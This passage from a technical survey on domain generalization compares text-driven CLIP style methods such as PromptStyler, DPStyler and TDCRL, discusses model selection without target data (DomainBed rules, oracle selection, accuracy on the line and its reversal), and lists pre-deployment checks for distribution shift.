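PromptStyler improves on zero-shot CLIP on both datasets, and by more on TerraIncognita. Compared with SelfReg and GVRT, which were trained on source images, it scores about eight points higher on PACS and 17 lower on TerraIncognita. Those two methods started from networks pretrained on ImageNet rather than from CLIP, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of source images. But if CLIP's pretraining is stronger, as the PACS results suggest, the gap on TerraIncognita understates how much the source images helped.

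The average also hides a large difference between locations. At location 38, PromptStyler almost matches the other methods. At location 100, it trails GVRT by 40 points and does little better than guessing among ten classes. Cho and colleagues suspect that these pictures, which show small animals in cluttered scenes, are very unlike CLIP's training data, and they expect better vision-language models to narrow the gap.

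An encoder that divides the picture more finely and training images from elsewhere both seem to help. *CATALOG* (2024) tested models on cropped TerraIncognita pictures, which makes the task easier. Zero-shot CLIP scored 32.2% and 26.6% on the dataset's two test sets with a ViT-B/32 encoder, and 39.1% and 34.7% with the finer ViT-B/16. CATALOG, trained on camera-trap images from the Serengeti, scored 48.6% and 41.9%. WildCLIP, also trained on Serengeti images, scored 40.4% and 38.9%, so part of CATALOG's gain must come from how it uses the images.

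### What the successors gain

Later methods still train on text but change how they make or use the styles. The table gives average accuracy on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet with three of CLIP's image encoders.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, "a photo of a" | 72.3% | 79.6% | 83.0% |
| PromptStyler, as published | 74.7% | 80.8% | 83.9% |
| PromptStyler, rerun for DPStyler | 73.3% | 79.8% | 82.2% |
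| DPStyler (2024) | 74.4% | 80.7% | 83.6% |
| PromptTA (2024) | 74.9% | 80.8% | 83.9% |
| BatStyler (2025) | 74.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| TDCRL (2025) | 75.5% | 81.7% | 84.6% |
| DoP (2026), adapts to test images | 74.9% | 82.0% | 83.3% |

DPStyler replaces learned styles with random styles and mixtures of ordinary adjectives, and trains a small module to remove style from the vectors. It beats the rerun of PromptStyler by about a point but falls slightly short of PromptStyler's published figures. The approach can also help when domains differ in surroundings rather than artistic style. On photographs of objects in settings such as grass, water and dim light, it raised accuracy from 80.1% to 82.4% with ResNet-50, but by less than a point with the larger encoders.

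*PromptTA* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) draws extra style vectors from a normal distribution fitted to the learned ones, and adds a store of text vectors for 11 named domains. The reported gains are 0.3 to 1.0 points over the paper's own runs of PromptStyler. Compared with PromptStyler's published results, the gain is 0.2 points with ResNet-50 and zero with the other two backbones.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) designed *BatStyler* for tasks with many classes. They found that PromptStyler's styles grow more alike as the number of class names rises, because each style has to preserve the meaning of every name. BatStyler therefore groups similar names, asks GPT-4 what each group has in common, and preserves only that broader meaning, such as "cat" for "tabby cat" and "tiger cat". On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, BatStyler scores 47.8% with ResNet-50, above the rerun of PromptStyler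 (46.9%) but below PromptStyler's published 49.5%.

*Text-Driven Causal Representation Learning for Source-Free Domain Generalization* (TDCRL; Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest lead over the published PromptStyler, at 0.7 to 0.9 points. The method trains a network to convert any vector into each of six named styles, then classifies the average of the six results. The paper presents this as a causal intervention that removes the influence of style, but the six style words include "sketch", "cartoon" and "photo", the names of three of the four PACS domains. *TDG* (2023) objected to an earlier method because its text also contained the names of the target domains. A method that uses such names has a description of the target, as PØDA does.

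This cannot explain TDCRL's largest gain with ResNet-50, 1.8 points on VLCS, because VLCS contains only photographs. But zero-shot CLIP, with the same encoder and prompt, scores 80.1% on VLCS in Cho and colleagues' paper and 82.0% in Zhou and colleagues', so differences in test set-up can change scores by as much as these gains.

The most recent of these methods, DoP, no longer avoids target data. In *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn a set of styles from text, pick the one closest to each test image, and adjust it until CLIP's predictions for altered copies of that image become more confident. DoP discards the adjustment after each image, but this is still test-time adaptation. It scores 1.2 points higher than PromptStyler with ViT-B/16 and 0.6 lower with ViT-L/14. Without the adjustment, it averages 75.8% with ViT-B/16, below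 plain CLIP, so its gain depends on seeing the test images. DoP also takes 170 milliseconds per image, compared with 7 for PromptStyler. The number of styles is tuned for each dataset, from two for VLCS to 50 for OfficeHome, which a developer who knew nothing about the target could not do.

DPStyler, PromptTA, TDCRL and DoP were tested on datasets where CLIP already does well, and none of the papers reports a result on TerraIncognita. For camera-trap images like those in TerraIncognita, models trained at other camera locations would probably help more than a better set of invented styles, because they have learned from pictures of small animals in the dark. This is a guess, since Frikha and colleagues tested DEKAN only on PACS and digits.

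## Choosing and judging a model without target data

Most of the methods described so far have settings to choose, such as the weight on an invariance penalty, the number of invented styles or when to stop training. Normally a developer tries several settings and keeps the one that does best on held-out examples like those the model will be used on. Without target data, the developer has no such examples and must choose a model and predict its accuracy by other means.

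Choosing a model is easier than forecasting its accuracy on the target. A score only has to rank the candidates correctly for the target, whereas a forecast has to be close to the actual accuracy. Even so, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it needs its own assumption about how the target relates to the sources. They consider a method incomplete if it does not specify how to choose its settings.

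### Three selection rules

DomainBed, their test bed, offers three rules:

- Pooled source validation: the developer sets aside part of each source (20% in DomainBed), trains on the rest and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on all the set-aside examples together. This assumes that the target resembles the sources.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation: for each choice of settings $c$, the developer trains $k$ models, each without one of the $k$ sources, and tests each model on the source it missed. The score is the average accuracy
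$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i\big(f_c^{(-i)}\big)$$
where $f_c^{(-i)}$ is the model trained without source $i$ and $A_i$ is accuracy on that source. The developer then retrains on all the sources with the winning settings. This assumes that the domains come from one meta-distribution and that average accuracy is the goal.
- Oracle selection: the developer picks the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the target.

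In a benchmark, leave-one-domain-out validation uses only the training domains. If sketches are the stand-in target on PACS, validation leaves out each of the other three styles in turn, and the sketches stay unused until the final test.

Both source-based rules can select the wrong model, as they do on Colored MNIST. Under either rule, a model that classifies by colour scores 85% and one that classifies by shape scores 75%. Both rules therefore select the colour model, which fails in the target domain, and only the oracle selects the shape model.

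The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of method. The table gives DomainBed's results for pooled training and IRM.

| Dataset and method | Pooled source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, pooled training | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Colored MNIST, IRM | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| Average of seven datasets, pooled training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
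| Average of seven datasets, IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

(Each domain of Colored MNIST serves as the target in turn here, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for a single target.)

IRM beats pooled training on average only with oracle selection, which uses target-domain data to choose the model. Leave-one-domain-out validation looks poor mainly because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, pooled training averages 68.7% accuracy with leave-one-domain-out validation and 69.5% with pooled source validation.

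### Scores that depend on the oracle

Oracle selection uses labelled target examples to choose a model, so the resulting score does not show what a developer could achieve without target data. A developer who had those examples could also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, but they report it because it can show whether a method is able to produce a good model at all. They limit it to 20 candidates per method and do not allow early stopping.

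Recent papers still choose settings on held-out data from the test domain for their main results. Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, propose a penalty that makes the slope and curvature of the loss similar across sources. With settings for both methods chosen on test-domain data, theirs averages 71.5% on five DomainBed datasets and pooled training averages 69.2%. They say they chose settings this way to follow the 2022 paper that introduced Fishr, one of the methods in their comparison. This makes their scores easier to compare with older ones, but nobody could obtain these scores without target data. The paper reports its results with source validation in an appendix.

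The difference between oracle selection and source validation can be larger than the gain a paper reports. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report an average of 71.7% on seven datasets, three points above pooled training, again with oracle selection. They give results under both selection rules only when they vary the method's settings. One version averages 70.5% with the oracle and 66.9% with source validation, and on TerraIncognita it falls from 53.9% to 46.5%. The 66.9% is the highest source-validated average in those tests, and it is almost equal to the DomainBed result for pooled training. None of the versions tested reaches 71.7% even with the oracle, so a better-tuned one might do better with source validation too.

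Deciding when to stop training raises the same problem. For each training run in their activity-recognition experiments, Napoli and Borin compared the checkpoint that did best on source data with the one that did best on target data. With three components combined, the source-selected checkpoints achieved about 53% of the gain available from the best checkpoints when the target was a new dataset, and 26% when it was a new phone position. One network was 1.0 point worse than pooled training when checkpoints were selected on source data, but 2.8 points better when they were selected on target data. The available gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the best of many checkpoints does well partly by luck.

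The choice of when to stop training may matter more with strong augmentation. In *PEER pressure*, Cho, Hwang and Lee (2025) trained models on single source domains and found that target accuracy fluctuated during training, and fluctuated more with more complex augmentation and more distant targets. Averaging the weights from several points in training greatly reduced the fluctuations but by itself raised accuracy only a little.

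### A selection rule tested on new datasets

A rule that uses the differences between sources ought to have an advantage over one that ignores them. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested this idea with an unusual precaution, designing the rule on some datasets and testing it on others:

1. Each task was a dataset with one domain held out as the target. For every task, Zaveri used the same 64 configurations of six training settings, such as the learning rate.
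2. On the eight tasks from VLCS and OfficeHome, Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 configurations and used the results to design a rule.
3. The rule keeps the 16 configurations that do best in pooled source validation. Among these, it picks the one with the highest average accuracy on left-out sources minus the standard deviation across those sources. It therefore favours settings that work about equally well everywhere.
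4. Zaveri froze the rule before training or testing anything on two further datasets, TerraIncognita and SVIRO. SVIRO contains synthetic images of the rear seats of ten car models, each of which is a domain.
5. On the 14 new targets, Zaveri compared the rule's choice with the choice of pooled source validation alone, training each choice five times.

The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that common classes do not dominate.

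| Dataset | Average difference, in points | Targets where the rule did better | Targets where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | +0.097 | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined difference runs from −0.685 to +0.960. The average is positive despite losses on nine targets because TerraIncognita has fewer targets, so each of them has more weight in the average. If all 14 targets were weighted equally, the difference would be −0.05 points. Results for individual targets varied far more, from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car.

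Robustness across the available sources did not reliably carry over to the target domain. In all 14 tasks the rule chose, as designed, a configuration that scored better on left-out sources than the one pooled validation chose, but only five of these configurations also did better in the target.

The interval includes a gain of almost a point, so this result does not show that the two rules are equally good. Other rules of this kind may also still work. Zaveri later compared nine variants, including the original, and none met the criteria for another test, but these comparisons reused datasets whose results were already known. The study provides little evidence about large pretrained models, because its models were small and trained briefly, with most layers frozen. Their balanced accuracy on TerraIncognita was only 20% to 31%. The study also provides little evidence about choosing between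 pooled training and IRM, because it compared settings for pooled training.

Random variation between training runs makes a small benefit hard to detect. When models were retrained with the same settings, the standard deviation of target accuracy was typically about 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. In 11 of the 14 tasks, the rule's choice was better in some of the five training runs and worse in others.

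Pooled validation had also left little room for improvement. On the eight design tasks, its choice was on average 0.9 points below the best of the 64 configurations, while the median configuration was 2.8 to 9.5 points below the best. It was good at avoiding bad settings, and it needed fewer training runs. It took 2,688 runs on the 14 new targets, and the frozen rule needed another 4,896. Pooled source validation is therefore probably the right starting point for a developer with a few sources and an ordinary model.

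### What source accuracy can forecast

A score that works well for choosing a model can still be a poor predictor of the model's accuracy on the target domain. In an earlier experiment on PACS and Amazon product reviews, Zaveri compared pooled source validation with a cautious score, the midpoint between the average and worst accuracy on left-out sources.

| Dataset and score used for selection | Score on the sources | Average accuracy in the targets |
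|---|---|---|
| PACS, pooled source validation | 94.4% | 73.5% |
| PACS, cautious score | 65.6% | 73.4% |
| Reviews, pooled source validation | 87.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviews, cautious score | 79.5% | 82.7% |

Choosing models by either score led to similar target accuracy, but pooled validation overestimated accuracy on PACS by 21 points, while the cautious score underestimated it by 8. The cautious score is low partly by design and partly because each test model trains on one fewer source. A developer could report both scores as a rough range, though a given target may fall outside it. Accuracy on sketches was only 53%.

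The practice of choosing by source accuracy rests on the premise that a model which is better in the source is also better in the target. The main evidence for it dates from 2021, when Miller and colleagues found a linear relation between the two accuracies across many models, datasets and settings. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". In its simplest form,

$$A_T \approx a + b\,A_S$$

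where $A_S$ and $A_T$ are accuracy in the source and target. If $b$ is positive, the model with the best source accuracy is also the best choice for the target. To forecast its accuracy, the developer needs to know $a$ and $b$ as well, and these depend on the target. Suppose target accuracy is source accuracy minus 5 points at one clinic, and twice source accuracy minus 110 points at another. A model with 90% source accuracy beats one with 85% at both clinics, but it scores 85% at the first and 70% at the second.

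Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, looked for better predictors of target error. They used pooled training to fit about 12,000 networks on VLCS, PACS and rotated digits, varying settings such as the learning rate. For each combination of sources and target, they calculated how well various quantities ranked the networks by target error, using a rank correlation in which 1 means a perfect ranking.

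| Quantity | Needs target inputs | Rank correlation with target error |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out source data | No | 0.71 |
| Uncertainty of predictions on source data | No | 0.60 |
| Uncertainty of predictions on target data | Yes | 0.73 |
| Divergence between source and target features | Yes | 0.15 |

(Uncertainty here means entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes.)

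Source error did well for a measure that requires no target data. Uncertainty on the target did slightly better overall, but only because of the results on rotated digits. Source error did better on VLCS and PACS.

The divergence, central to the bound in the section on impossibility, ranked the networks poorly. Many networks classified both source and target data well even though their source and target features were far apart. In one version, the sum of the bound's three terms gave a correlation of 0.50, but this fell to 0.14 without the joint error, which requires target labels.

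Source error also cannot be used to tell an easy target from a hard one, because a model's source error is the same whatever the target. Vedantam and colleagues took networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees and tested them at 15 and 0 degrees. Most did clearly worse at 0 degrees, which is further from the training range.

### When better source accuracy makes the target worse

The relation between source and target accuracy can also reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that this happened when the network memorised wrong labels in the training data and the data also contained spurious features.

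Researchers trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. In one version, they also corrupted labels with probability 0.5.

| Training | Relation of source to target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, fitted perfectly | Positive |
| Corrupted labels, fitted perfectly | Negative |
| Corrupted labels, not fitted perfectly | Positive, but weaker |

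The last row includes networks that were narrower, more strongly regularised or stopped early in training. On Colored MNIST, the relation was also positive with little label noise and negative with a lot. A noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not how common it is.

Their explanation is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using features that have nothing to do with the task. Each such feature has little effect on source accuracy, but a shift can move many of them at once. For a linear classifier, suppose that $n$ irrelevant features have weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and that the shift pushes them against these weights by $\gamma$ on average, with a spread of $\sigma$. Let $C$ be the highest score that the classifier gives any input, where a positive score means the positive class. If $C \le \tau\gamma n$, the probability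 that a correctly classified positive input gets the wrong label after the shift is at least

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right)$$

With weights of 0.1 and $\gamma = \sigma = C = 1$, this is 15% for 12 irrelevant features and 92% for 20. When some labels were wrong in the linear experiments, more training data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, because there were more wrong labels to memorise. A developer with noisy labels therefore has a reason to stop training early, even if source accuracy is still rising.

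A strong enough spurious feature can cause a reversal without label noise if the comparison is between training sets. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes a test in which colour was correlated with object type. When the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% on data with the same bias but fell by 21% on unbiased data.

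### Benchmarks that cannot show the harm

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that source and target accuracy rise together on most benchmarks because the benchmarks are flawed, not because harmful spurious features are rare. The targets do not change the spurious correlations in a way that does harm. For example, if cows stand on grass and camels on sand in both the sources and the target, a model that looks at the ground will do well in both, so a test of robustness needs a target with cows on sand. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a theoretical condition that the spurious correlation must reverse in the target or become much weaker. Benchmarks that meet this condition do not show a strong positive relation between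 source and target accuracy.

If Salaudeen and colleagues are right, pooled training's success on the usual benchmarks is weak evidence that it will do well on targets where a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses. But a benchmark made up only of such reversals would not show how often reversals occur in practice.

Within a single target, average accuracy can also hide groups of examples on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called OODSelect to search target datasets for such groups. It found them in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the target examples. Such a search will find some subsets by chance, but the paper reports that the examples in the subsets it found share recognisable content.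 At a hospital, patients with one rare condition could form such a group, and choosing the model with the best source accuracy would harm them even if it helped patients on average.

### Checks before deployment

A developer can test each assumption with existing data. The most useful way to check whether new domains resemble the old ones is to hold out a domain of a different kind. If a model is going from city hospitals to a rural clinic, the smallest and most remote source hospital is a harder and more relevant test than another city hospital. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes a similar selection rule, which uses a validation domain unlike both the training and the test domains. The rule assumes that models that do well on the validation domain will also do well in the target. The developer should use one held-out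 domain to choose the settings and another to judge the result, because the selected model's score on the first is partly luck.

A developer can test a supposedly stable relation by removing or adding a suspected spurious feature. With the metal markers on X-rays described earlier, the developer can crop the markers out, or paste them onto X-rays of healthy patients, and see whether the predictions change. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reversed an artificial correlation in the test data. When the correlation had been extremely strong in training, pooled training did worse than chance. Specialised methods did better, but still much worse than a model trained without the artificial correlation.

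This check finds only features that somebody suspects, and artificial changes may not resemble real ones. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that robustness to synthetic shifts does not guarantee robustness to natural ones. Mintun and colleagues' test for known transformations, which uses held-back distortions that are dissimilar, has the same limits.

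Developers can judge a model with less guesswork if they can draw a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ in the target. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses such a diagram and source data to calculate a classifier's worst possible error in the target, and applies this to models trained on Colored MNIST. If the diagram wrongly marks a mechanism as stable, the true error may be higher than the calculated worst case.

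When metadata are available, the developer should test methods outside the training range. In the altitude example, the developer can leave out the highest hospital, at 1,000 metres, where the right cut-off is 60. A method that averages the other two hospitals' models cannot go above 55, so it fails, while one that extends the trend predicts 60 and passes. Passing supports using the method at 1,200 metres, but is weak evidence about 3,000 metres.

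For pretrained models, the developer can compute alignment scores on stand-in images, such as labelled pictures from another clinic with a similar handheld camera. If many score below about 0.21, the value at which Teterwak and colleagues split their datasets, pretraining has probably not prepared the model well. That value comes from one version of CLIP, so a developer using another model would first have to find the score at which its accuracy starts to fall. For text-driven methods, a carmaker that has pictures of rain but none of smoke can test whether the phrase "driving in rain" works better than random noise. If it does not, the carmaker has little reason to trust a phrase about smoke.

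None of these checks can rule out a change that is absent from the sources, the stand-ins and the developer's list of suspected changes. The hospital's model could pass every check and still fail at clinic C, where a local food raises the blood marker, because no other hospital's patients eat that food and nobody thought to simulate its effect. To discover the problem, someone would have to compare the model's predictions with the diagnoses of patients at the clinic.
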